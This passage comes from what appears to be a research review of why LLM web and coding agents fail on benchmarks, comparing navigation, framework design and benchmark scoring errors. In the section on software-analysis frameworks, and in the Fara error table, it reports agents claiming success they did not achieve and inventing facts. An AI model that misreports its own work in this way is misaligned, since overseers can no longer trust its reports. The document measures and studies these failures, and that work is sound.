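| Annotation or environment | The benchmark's answer was wrong or ambiguous, or the site misbehaved | 19.8% |

These shares correspond to about 175 execution failures and 37 retrieval failures. The agent solved 514 tasks, so it failed in roughly a quarter of the runs in which it reached the right page, excluding runs affected by the step limit or problems with the benchmark. Choosing the wrong page caused failures in fewer than 5% of all tasks.

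Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEBXSKILL*, reached a similar result with a different aid. Their agent has a library of 591 short procedures, such as searching a shop for a product. An LLM extracted these procedures from other agents' runs on invented tasks. The agent can call a procedure as a single action, and the framework carries out the clicks. With GPT-5 and a limit of 30 steps, the agent solved 69.5% of a cleaned set of 154 WebArena tasks.

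The team inspected all the failed runs and sorted them into six categories. The largest was wrong answer extraction, in which the agent completed the whole workflow correctly but reported the wrong answer. In a separate breakdown, 38% of failures were runs where the procedures worked but the agent made a mistake in a later step. In another 36%, the agent never used a procedure. If this breakdown covers the GPT-5 runs, it includes only 47 failures, and each of these two groups has fewer than 20 runs.

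Both agents had help reaching the right page, which on this view is no longer the main problem. An agent that a program carries to the right page has few chances to get lost, so most of its remaining failures will occur after it arrives. The 58.7% therefore describes an agent with navigation help, and an agent without it could have a very different mix of failures. Both teams were also labelling the failures of systems they had built, and both concluded that most of the remaining fault lay with the model's decisions and not with their own component. The labels may well be right, but they depend on judgement, and a check by outsiders would make them more convincing.

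One WebNavigator experiment tests the importance of navigation more directly. It ran GPT-4o on WebArena's Reddit-style forum and varied only how deeply the program had explored the site beforehand. The agent solved 63.2% of the tasks with a map one level deep, 70.8% with two levels and 75.5% with four. Pages missing from the shallow map probably account for most of the 12-point difference. At least for GPT-4o on this site, finding the right page was a real obstacle without a deep enough map.

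### A benchmark built around several pages

*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against this view. In 90% of a random sample of 100 failed tasks, the agent had not reached all the pages it needed. In 40% the agent stopped early, and in 40% it relied too heavily on the site's search box. The agents were Browser Use and AgentOccam, two widely used web-agent frameworks, both running GPT-4o.

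The tasks come from a program that crawls live websites, pairs up related pages and has an LLM write a question that needs information from both. One task is to find the combined price of two models of football boots and which has the higher customer rating. People solved 85% of the tasks, while the agents often solved fewer than 20–30%.

The more pages a task requires an agent to find, the more likely it is to miss one. If an agent finds any given page 80% of the time and the chances are independent, it will find both pages in 64% of two-page tasks and all three in 51% of three-page tasks. A benchmark made entirely of such tasks will produce many failures to find a page. It also leaves out form-filling and checkout, so an agent can't fail by forgetting to save a form, as it can on WebArena.

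The number of pages can't explain everything, though. On WebArena's multi-site tasks, the agent with the map never failed by choosing the wrong page. One of these tasks is to find the route from Allentown to the home of a customer named Amanda Kim. An agent has to look up her address in the shop's administration pages and then switch to the map site. The agent with the map went straight to each page, while a standard agent without one gave up too soon. The GTA agents had no map, and their model was older than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, so agent design and model could each explain part of the gap between the studies.

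### The same run under different labels

The percentages from Huang and colleagues add up to 170% because a run can have more than one label. At least 30 of the 100 runs must have both missed a page and stopped early. In the football boots task, for example, an agent that opened the first product page, read the price of $110 and answered at once would get both labels.

Gan and colleagues, who give each run one main label, would probably label this run a premature answer. Under the WebNavigator scheme it could be an execution failure, since the agent reached a page it had asked for and then misjudged whether it was finished. The same run could therefore count toward the 90% in one study and the 58.7% in another, even if everyone agreed on what the agent had done.

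Other failure labels don't show whether the agent had reached the right page. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used an automated analyser on runs from WebArena-Lite and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half of them. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), a November paper with almost the same text, puts the figure at about 42–49% of failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma model. An agent can get stuck on the right page or on the way to it, so these results support neither side. Splitting the task into explicit subgoals during the run raised Gemini's success rate by about 10 points, which suggests that losing track of the task was part of the problem.

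### The first consequential error in 102 runs

The most detailed public classification of web failures covers GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite. Gan and colleagues classified the 102 runs from their best set-up that still counted as failures after human review. That set-up allowed 25 actions and included two aids. A memory module checked after each action whether the page had changed as intended and updated the agent's notes. For 143 of the 165 tasks, the agent also had a written guide that described the usual route through the site but didn't give the answer.

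Each label describes the first error that materially hurt the run's chances of success. The error could be an action, an omission or an unsupported belief, but not a harmless detour.

| Main failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without finding anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
| Unfinished exploration: the budget ran out before the agent reached the necessary page or state | 13 | 12.7% |
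| Premature answer: the agent answered before it had the evidence or a confirmation | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid action: the browser could not execute the command | 9 | 8.8% |
| Incomplete form or edit, such as a missing save | 8 | 7.8% |
| Repeating exactly the same action | 7 | 6.9% |
| Wrong value or item | 6 | 5.9% |
| A click that changed nothing | 4 | 3.9% |
| Repeated searches | 3 | 2.9% |
| Unsupported guess | 3 | 2.9% |
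| Going back and forth between pages | 2 | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 2 | 2.0% |

The table is much better evidence of how these 102 runs went wrong than of where, because only a few categories imply a location. An agent that left a form unsaved, for instance, had evidently found the form. At most one run was coded as acting on the wrong page or site, but this doesn't mean the rest reached the right one. The 13 runs with unfinished exploration include agents that never did, and the largest group, scrolling, could occur on a right or a wrong page.

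The amount of scrolling also depends on the framework. The WebNavigator agent has six actions, and none of them is scrolling, so it could not produce the most common failure in this table.

Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that agents get stuck in loops because they reread the whole page at every step, which fills their context with irrelevant text until they no longer recognise that they have been in the same place before. They propose rereading the page only after a change, such as a new address or a failed click, but their paper offers no experiments. The model that Gan and colleagues describe received a simplified version of the current page, a list of past actions and its notes, and it still scrolled in circles. An accumulation of old pages is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

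The written guides also test whether navigation was the obstacle. With the memory module in both cases, the agent solved 57 tasks without a guide and 63 with one, after human review. Twenty tasks succeeded only with the guide and 14 only without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). On one task about a token for an RSS feed, the guide sent the agent to a page for a different kind of token. On the 20 tasks that succeeded only with the guide, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, so good directions probably saved a lot of wandering. The result doesn't show that navigation is solved, because a written hint is much weaker help than a program that takes the agent to the page. The guides also listed form fields and points to check, so any effect may not come from help with navigation alone.

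With one run per task, it is impossible to say how many of those 34 reversals came from the guide and how many from chance. The same uncertainty applies to the failure labels. The 25-action limit matters too, because an agent that was slow but on course could run out of actions and count as a failure. The results also come from a single framework, in which the model chooses its actions from simplified page text. (Screenshots go to the module that checks each action.)

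### Measuring progress within a run

A failed run may have accomplished nothing or nearly everything. To measure the difference, Gan and colleagues divide each task into m subgoals that a reviewer can check. After step t, zₖ(t) is 1 if the recorded pages or site data confirm subgoal k, and 0 otherwise. Verified progress is the share of subgoals confirmed at that point:

P(t) = [z₁(t) + z₂(t) + … + zₘ(t)] / m

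The change from one step to the next is:

Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1)

A negative Δ means the agent has undone something, for example by overwriting a correct entry. Subgoals have equal weight unless the task specifies otherwise. Missing or ambiguous evidence counts as 0, and the agent's own claims of progress don't count as evidence.

Take the task of finding January's three best-selling products, with three subgoals: open the bestseller report, enter January's dates, and run the report so that the products appear. An invented run might go like this:

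| Step | What the agent does | P | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opens the report | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| 6 | Finishes entering the dates | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 7 | Changes the end date to 28 February by mistake | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 8 | Corrects the date | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 9 | Runs the report | 1 | +1/3 |

The completion step is step 9, when all three subgoals first hold. If the agent then scrolls for four steps and answers at step 14, its overrun is four actions, because the measure allows one action for the answer. Gan and colleagues also record the highest progress so far, which stays at 2/3 despite the mistake at step 7.

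The analysis covered 40 failures in which the agent used all 25 actions. The highest verified progress in each run averaged 56.2%. Eight runs reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. The agents had therefore left part of the task undone and had not merely failed to submit a finished result.

The percentages are rough, since opening a report counts as much as running it. The number of subgoals also limits the possible scores. A run with three equally weighted subgoals can't reach 80% without completing all three, so the eight runs must have come from tasks with at least five subgoals or with unequal weights.

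### Failing to stop and failing to finish

Two tasks from the same audit show why it matters whether the agent completed the work. Task 35 asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. GPT 5.5 found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, and had marked the task complete in its notes by step four. It then tried to submit the answer with commands that the browser could not execute. It eventually stopped correctly, but the run was still recorded as an execution error.

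In task 149, the agent had to produce a February sales report. It chose the right period and entered the dates, then stopped without running the report. The task was incomplete, and the reviewers kept the run classified as a failure. The agent succeeded in the paired run without a guide.

Both agents reached the right page, so classifying failures only by the page reached would group them together, but they need different fixes. A framework could prevent the failure on task 35 by checking the format of the final command and telling the agent how to correct it. That would not help on task 149, where the agent needed to check that the report was on the screen before it stopped. Allowing more steps would not have helped there either, because the agent ended the run itself.

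### Agents that work from screenshots

Most of this evidence comes from agents that read a page's underlying text and choose elements from a list. Agents that work from screenshots have to find a button in an image and give the coordinates to click, so they can also fail by getting the coordinates wrong. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained three such models at Microsoft, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model sees the last three screenshots, a shortened page address, and its earlier thoughts and actions.

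Their error taxonomy has six groups:

- choosing the wrong item or value
- making claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support
- poor execution or strategy, including unfinished work
- mishandling a point that needs the user's permission
- making changes that nobody requested
- errors in using the tools, such as a click that misses its target

An LLM judge looks for every error in a run, so one run can appear in several groups. The table lists the most common specific errors for the largest Fara model and GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

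| Error | Fara-1.5 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete task execution: skipped a subgoal or stopped early | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| The agent's claim contradicts the evidence | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| The click misses the intended target | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrong value or missed condition | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| The agent had the information but didn't deliver it | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| The agent invented a fact | 16.9% | 9.8% |

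It isn't clear what these are percentages of. They are unlikely to be percentages of all runs. In the corresponding table for the easier WebVoyager benchmark, the figure for GPT-5.4's execution errors is 74.6%, although the team's GPT-5.4 agent passes 93.4% of the tasks. They are more likely percentages of the runs in which the judge found at least one error. If so, the table shows the mix of errors and can't be used to compare how often the two models make them.

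Several of these errors happen after the agent has reached the right page, such as aiming at the right button but missing it, or misreporting what the page shows. But the most common label, incomplete execution, covers both agents that never opened a second page and agents that reached the right page but forgot to press "save".

Awadallah and colleagues also report results that can be roughly compared with WebNavigator's 58.7%. On WebTailBench, their benchmark of live websites, LLM judges score process and outcome separately. The largest Fara model passed on process in 72.9% of runs and on outcome in 40.2%. So at least 32.7% of runs passed on process but failed on outcome, which is about 55% of all outcome failures. For GPT-5.4, which scored 79.6% on process and 57.4% on outcome, the same calculation gives about 52%.

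In one such run, the 9-billion-parameter model had to find five chemistry research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, that LinkedIn marked as open to early applicants. It opened the right search, collected five listings and returned them in eight steps. One job was in Verona, Wisconsin, so the run failed.

This is fairly good evidence for the view, because these models had no site map, but it is indirect. A run needs only 0.8 out of 1 to pass on process, so it could miss a necessary page and still pass. The rubric also covers much more than navigation.

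### What common tasks and labels would settle

The studies differ in tasks, models, aids and labels, so the published percentages can't be used to separate the effects of each. The most useful experiment would run the same agents on WebArena and GTA, with and without a site map, several times per task. If GPT-4o with a map still missed most of the required pages on GTA, the tasks would be the main reason for the 90%. If it reached them and then gave wrong answers, the GTA result would mostly be due to the agents' lack of a map.

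The labels would also have to separate facts that current schemes combine. For each run, annotators could record whether the agent opened every necessary page, whether the required information appeared, whether the site reached the requested state and whether the agent submitted a valid answer. They could often check the first from the page addresses in the log, although they would need to allow for tasks with more than one possible route. Researchers could then calculate how often agents fail after opening every page they need, and compare that rate across benchmarks even when one has many more multi-page tasks than another.

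## The view that the framework around the model shapes its failures

The framework sets which tools and instructions the model gets, how much of the run stays in its context, and when the run stops. On this view, these choices also determine which errors an agent can make. In the web studies, for example, an agent without a scroll action can't waste its run scrolling. A stronger version of the view is that the framework also affects how a behaviour relates to success, so frequent errors might correlate with success in one framework and with failure in another.

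The idea goes back to the SWE-agent experiments of 2024, in which the same model performed substantially differently when the interface through which it worked on the code was changed. Later experiments give good evidence that the framework affects how agents fail. The evidence that it affects which tasks they solve is weaker, at least for strong models in well-made frameworks.

### Removing the plan or the tools

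Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small framework with parts they could switch on and off. One part is a to-do list, which the model writes at the start and sees again before every step. Another is a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without them, the model has to do this by writing shell commands.

They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified, once per task in each setting. An LLM judge then labelled each failed run with the earliest stage that went wrong: finding the file, finding the lines, writing the patch or checking it. Three people independently labelled 50 of these failures and agreed closely with the judge (kappa between 0.81 and 1.00).

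The table gives the share of failed runs that went wrong at finding the file, with the share of all tasks solved in brackets.

| Model | Plan and tools | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 56.3% (25.2%) | 73.8% (13.6%) | 76.6% (10.2%) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.3% (44.0%) | 40.1% (46.6%) | 42.9% (42.4%) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 16.4% (65.8%) | 17.5% (67.8%) | 20.5% (69.4%) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 16.0% (68.6%) | 20.3% (69.0%) | 41.4% (45.4%) |

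For the smallest model, removing either part of the framework produced many more localization failures. About 210 runs failed to find the right file with the full framework, 320 without the plan, and 340 with only a shell. Total failures also rose, so localization failures grew more in number than as a share of all failures. Failures at writing the patch fell from about 120 to 80 without the plan and 60 with only a shell, because fewer runs got that far.

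The small model's runs ended early, but it hadn't become worse at searching. Without the plan, its median run fell from 40 steps to 5, and the share of runs that ended without an edit rose from 28% to 69%. With only a shell, it kept calling tools it knew from training that the framework no longer offered, and two thirds of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. "Failed to find the file" accurately describes a run that stops this early, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have found the file.

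The larger models did about as well without the plan. With only a shell, the 550B model did slightly better, while Mistral's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 23 points and a third of its runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in a shell, Mistral solved 44% of tasks with only a shell and 37% with the tools, though the difference could be chance because the benchmark has only 89 tasks. The same change to a framework can therefore cause a failure in one model, have little effect on another and possibly help on a different benchmark.

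### Running out of context

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's conversation grows with every step, so a long run can fill the window. Fan and colleagues compared a framework that ends the run when this happens with versions that shorten or summarize older material.

With a 32,000-token window and no context management, an average of 79% of SWE-bench runs across the four models ended because the window was full, compared with none when context was managed. The 550B model solved 6.4% of tasks without management and between 51% and 58% with it, depending on the method. Most of the unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code, so someone who read only those traces could easily conclude that the model was bad at finding it.

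Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar effect with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening older tool results and stepping in when the agent stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, with no change to the model. The same settings helped three other models.

These windows are far smaller than those of most current models. With a 128,000-token window, context management raised the average SWE-bench score in Fan and colleagues' experiment by only 2.7 points. The results show that a framework can cause or prevent a whole category of failure, but running out of context probably explains few of the failures of large-window models on tasks of this length.

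### Different frameworks on the same setup tasks

Experiments that switch off one part of a framework leave most of it unchanged, but Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) compared four quite different frameworks in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*. In each of the 35 tasks, an agent had to install a tool that analyses software, such as a bug finder, and run it on a real C, C++ or Java project. They ran each framework with four models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash) and checked one run of each task by hand.

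| Framework | How it works | Average success | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | Searches the web, then writes complete setup scripts | 10% | Building the software, 60% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Runs commands and edits files one step at a time | 37% | Wrong results, 48%; misusing the analysis tool, 44% |
| ExecutionAgent | Prepares a working container, then runs the task in it | 57% | Unreadable model output, 50%; building the software, 20% |
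| AnalysisAgent | Works through four fixed stages and has an LLM check the result | 79% | Misusing the analysis tool, 50% |

The failure figures come from 182 failed runs, and a run can have more than one label. The team left out infrastructure crashes and runs with missing logs. Based on the success rates, there were about 304 failures in all, so the labeled runs cover roughly 60% of them.

Some of these failures follow from the framework's design. RAG-Agent can't try out single commands in the container, so it has to rewrite its scripts and start again after each error. On one task it used all 120 attempts trying to build an analysis tool without detecting that the container lacked the software for compiling C++. Mini-SWE-Agent lets the model decide when the work is finished. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it reported success on every task but had succeeded on only 57% of them.

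The unreadable output is harder to attribute to the model or the framework alone. It occurred mainly when ExecutionAgent ran DeepSeek-V3.2, which often returned empty replies that the framework couldn't interpret. The run then used up its steps without doing anything. Either a model that always replied or a framework that handled empty replies better would have avoided the problem.

Every model ran in every framework, so the study also allows a rough comparison of their effects. Average success rates ranged from 10% to 79% across frameworks and from 28% to 64% across models, so the framework mattered more here. The choice of frameworks exaggerates their effect, because RAG-Agent is very basic and the team built AnalysisAgent for these tasks after seeing how the others failed. Mini-SWE-Agent and ExecutionAgent, which both already existed, differed by 20 percentage points.

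The best evidence that the framework's design matters comes from switching off parts of AnalysisAgent while keeping the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The framework normally reduces long build logs to the lines that probably show an error. When the model got the raw logs instead, success fell from 31 of 35 tasks (89%) to 18 (51%). Removing the fixed stages lowered it to 60%. Bouzenia and colleagues ran each version only once, but a difference of 13 tasks is unlikely to be chance.

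### The same behaviour in 126 configurations

Ma and colleagues tested the bolder version of this view, that the same behaviour can mean different things in different frameworks. They used 64,380 SWE-bench Verified runs from 43 frameworks. Because the runs came from public submissions, the researchers couldn't choose which models ran in which frameworks, so they looked for parts of the data in which either the model or the framework stayed the same.

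The study compared runs of the same model in different frameworks, using Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, each of which appears in six to eight frameworks. It measured behaviours such as the share of actions spent searching, editing or testing. For the typical measure, the framework accounted for 78% of the variation between Claude 4 Sonnet's runs, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study also compared 33 models in a single framework, mini-SWE-agent.

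They then compared how much variation the framework and the model each explained among configurations with similar traces. The framework explained more in 44 of 63 comparisons. The exception was long runs with searching spread throughout, where the model explained more in 12 of 18. This is strong evidence that frameworks change what agents do, which isn't surprising, since their instructions and tools are meant to do that.

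For each configuration, Ma and colleagues compared resolved runs with failed ones to see whether a behaviour is associated with success. Their measure, r, is the chance that a randomly chosen resolved run has a lower value than a randomly chosen failed run, minus the chance that it has a higher value. If resolved runs have the lower error rate in 60% of such pairs and the higher one in 40%, r is 0.2.

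Ma and colleagues could calculate r for 119 configurations. A lower error rate (the share of steps that return an error) was associated with success in 47 and with failure in 48. The other 24 showed no clear direction. They suggest that errors are normal in frameworks built around quick cycles of editing and testing, but a sign of trouble in frameworks that encourage long, careful searches. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

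An even split isn't enough to show that the meaning changes. If errors had nothing to do with success anywhere, about half of the configurations would still fall on each side by luck. The heterogeneity statistic I² helps to rule this out. It estimates how much of the variation in r between configurations is more than sampling noise:

I² = 1 − (K − 1) / Q

K is the number of configurations. Q is the sum of the squared distances between each configuration's r and the average, with more weight on the precisely measured ones. If every configuration had the same true r, Q would be around K − 1, here 118, and I² would be near 0 (negative values count as 0). For error rate, I² is 69.4%, so Q is about 386, more than three times what noise alone would produce. The configurations therefore differ in their true r, even if some of the 95 are on their side of the split by chance.

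Resolved runs were shorter in 111 of the 119 configurations, so the link between run length and success varies mainly in strength. I² for run length is 91.4%, but I² doesn't measure whether the direction of the link varies across configurations.

### What the 64% refers to

Ma and colleagues report that the framework explains 64% of the variance for mean turns (the number of steps), and the model family explains 10%. It would be easy to read this as 64% of the variation in run length, or even in success. It is neither. It is the share of the variation between configurations in r, with sampling noise removed:

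R² = 1 − (variance in true r left after grouping) / (total variance in true r)

If run length predicted failure strongly in every configuration of one framework and weakly in every configuration of another, whatever the model, the framework would explain all of the variance in how well run length predicts failure. The result is therefore about how useful run length is as a warning sign in different configurations.

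The comparison with 10% also overstates the framework's influence, because there are 43 frameworks but only six model families. Dividing 119 configurations among 43 frameworks leaves so few in each group that even meaningless groups will seem to explain much of the variance. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The 64% is clearly above that, but it should be compared with 33% rather than zero.

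For error rate, the framework's share is 35.5%, about what random labels produce. This is a serious problem for the bolder view, because error rate is the study's best example of a signal that changes direction. The data show that the meaning of error rate varies between configurations, but not that the framework is the reason. Seven of the 13 continuous measures passed the shuffling test. Six concern the length or shape of the run, and the seventh is how often one error leads to another.

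Even for those seven, the framework's effect is hard to separate from the model's. Thirty-six of the frameworks appear with only one model family, so some of the 64% could come from the model. Configurations also solve different sets of tasks, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could produce some of the changes in direction.

### The case for the model

Mehtiyev and Assunção reach the opposite conclusion, that both behaviour and success depend mainly on the model. In their 19 configurations, changing the model moved the score by up to 51.5 points within SWE-agent and up to 31.5 within OpenHands. Changing the framework around the same model made less difference, and that difference shrank over three generations of Claude.

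| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 66.6% | OpenHands, 70.4% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands, 78.3% | Sonar, 79.2% | 0.9 points |

The trend is less clear than it appears, because the last row compares a different pair of frameworks. The data also include a third framework, EPAM-AI, which scored 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Including it raises the spread for that model from 3.8 points to 10.2. The gap still shrinks, but the evidence is only two or three leaderboard entries per model.

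Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents agreed on a task, meaning that both solved it or both failed. Agents using the same model in different frameworks agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85–88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents using different models in the same framework agreed on 47–85% of tasks in SWE-agent and 66–88% in OpenHands.

Much of this difference comes from the scores themselves. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%. With that gap, their outcomes can match on at most 48.5% of tasks, however similar their strengths are. The low end of the range mostly reflects some models being much better than others. A fairer comparison would use different models with similar scores. The best-matched pair of models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks, as many as any two frameworks did with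 Claude 4 Sonnet.

In these data, the model clearly matters more than the framework for the overall score. It is less certain that the model also determines which tasks an agent solves after accounting for the agent's overall score.

### Passing a task and behaving in a certain way

The two studies mostly measure different things. Mehtiyev and Assunção's main results are about whether a run passes, while Ma and colleagues' 64% is about whether a behaviour helps predict a pass. A framework can greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing its score.

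When Fan and colleagues removed the to-do list from their stronger models, the median run of Nemotron-3 550B grew from 74 steps to 108, and Mistral's grew from 53 to 68, mostly because the agents spent longer checking their edits. Their scores changed by only 2.0 and 0.4 points. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that Claude 4 Sonnet also behaved differently depending on the framework. In SWE-agent it wrote more scripts to reproduce bugs, while in OpenHands, whose instructions are 16 times as long, it searched more. It did about the same amount of checking in both.

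*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern on another coding benchmark. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the choice of framework affected cost more than accuracy.

The model usually matters more than the framework to someone choosing an agent. But anyone reading the agent's traces still needs to know the framework, since a run of 90 steps could be normal in one framework and unusually long in another.

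### Comparing frameworks with reruns

Leaderboard data usually hold one run per task, so a small gap between frameworks in either study is hard to interpret. For example, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in two frameworks on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That gap is 5.7 points, and ten runs of one unchanged configuration on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points.

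Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite that figure and come closest to a decisive experiment. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the framework changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning an identical configuration.

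No framework was best for every model, and the choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of framework. In Claude Code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 or 11 of the 45 tasks in each run, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37.

With only 45 tasks, the experiment would miss a real gap of a dozen points about half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons on those tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between two frameworks.

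The clearest exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two frameworks. Some of the model's replies hit the output limit, and OpenCode didn't let it continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. As with the empty replies in ExecutionAgent, the problem came from a particular combination of model and framework, so a ranking of frameworks based on one model would have been wrong for another.

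These three frameworks are mature and widely used, so the results don't rule out harm from a poor one. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one framework scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a bad connection can make a good model score poorly.

A full experiment would also include weaker frameworks, run every model in every framework several times on the same tasks, and label how each run failed. If the framework shapes failures, two failed runs of a model on the same task should have the same label more often when they share a framework than when they don't. Because every framework would run every model family, the results would also show how much of Ma and colleagues' 64% is due to the framework. Liu and Han already have many of the necessary runs, but they measured only pass rates and costs. Labelling the failures in those runs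 would be an easy first step.

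## The view that many recorded failures are errors of the benchmark

A benchmark can record a failure even when neither the model nor the framework made a mistake, because the evaluator rejected correct work or the task was impossible. On this view, such cases are common enough to make failure rates a poor measure of what agents can't do.

On web benchmarks, people who reviewed failed runs attributed roughly 10–20% of them to errors in the benchmark. On coding benchmarks, flawed tests can explain only a small part of a weak agent's failures, but they could explain most of the strongest agents' failures.

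### How correct work fails the check

The simplest cause is strict answer matching. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of more tedious web tasks, also reviews WebArena. It describes questions where the agent's answer must match the stored one exactly, although the agent isn't told to return only the answer. A correct answer inside a full sentence therefore fails. On some other tasks, an LLM compares the two answers, but it can also reject a correct one over a superficial formatting difference.

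On coding tasks, the tests may require something that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551, where the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name still gets an import error.

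The task text can also leave out some of what the tests check. In sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library, the developers fixed three problems with one function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Some tasks fail because the environment is broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) describes a desktop task that asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper about a web agent, notes that WebArena's sites can keep changes from earlier runs, so one task can affect the outcome of another. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they need could not be downloaded.

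### Failed web runs after human review

Gan and colleagues used the most direct method, reviewing every failed run to decide whether the agent had done the task. They overturned a failure if the answer was correct but differed in format, included harmless extra text, or listed items in a different order when the task didn't specify one. They also overturned failures where the agent had made the requested change to the site but the evaluator failed to detect it. They did not accept half-finished forms or answers without evidence on the page.

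The table covers their four GPT 5.5 settings, each run once on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Setting | Passes by the evaluator | Passes after review | Recorded failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module, 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 of 116 (8%) |
| Memory module and guide, 15 actions | 49 | 61 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Memory module, 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 of 122 (11%) |
| Memory module and guide, 25 actions | 51 | 63 | 12 of 114 (11%) |

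Across the four settings, the evaluator was wrong about 47 of 468 recorded failures, or 10%. These errors have a larger proportional effect on the score, because the agents succeeded on so few tasks. In the third setting, runs wrongly recorded as failures make up a quarter of all successes.

The errors also distorted a comparison between settings. In the evaluator's original scores, the agent with only the memory module completed six fewer tasks when it was allowed 25 actions instead of 15. After review, the difference was one task. Someone who trusted the original scores might have searched the traces for ways that longer runs hurt the agent, when evaluator errors caused most of the apparent drop.

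Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the score. If the evaluator also wrongly passed some runs, the best setting had fewer than 63 true successes. They also do not report how often two reviewers agreed on a correction.

### How rules and LLM judges compare with experts

Checking passes as well as failures can reveal errors in both directions. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 web runs with those assigned by the benchmarks' own rules and by LLM judges.

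The rules had a precision of 83.8%, meaning the experts agreed with about five in six passes. Their recall was 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successful. In one example, an agent correctly named Acadia National Park, but a string-matching rule rejected the wording of its answer.

LLM judges were less precise than the rules. None had a precision above about 70%, so roughly three in ten or more of the runs they passed were failures. The ranking of the agents also depended on which evaluator scored them. Replacing strict rules with an LLM judge therefore doesn't eliminate scoring errors, although it may reduce the number of correct answers rejected for their wording.

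A recall of 55.9% means that the rules reject nearly half of the real successes, not that nearly half of the recorded failures are mistakes. If 300 of 1,000 runs really succeed, the rules pass 168 of those 300 and reject 132. At a precision of 83.8%, they also pass about 32 runs that really failed. That leaves 800 recorded failures, of which 132, or about one in six, are mistakes.

If the same precision applied to Gan and colleagues' best setting, about eight of the 51 original passes would be undeserved, and the true number of successes would be around 55. This is only a rough estimate, since the agents and tasks were different.

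Dong and colleagues directly measured the share of recorded failures that were mistaken. They took 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, including 93 from Lù and colleagues' data. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Share of failures that were mistaken |
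|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
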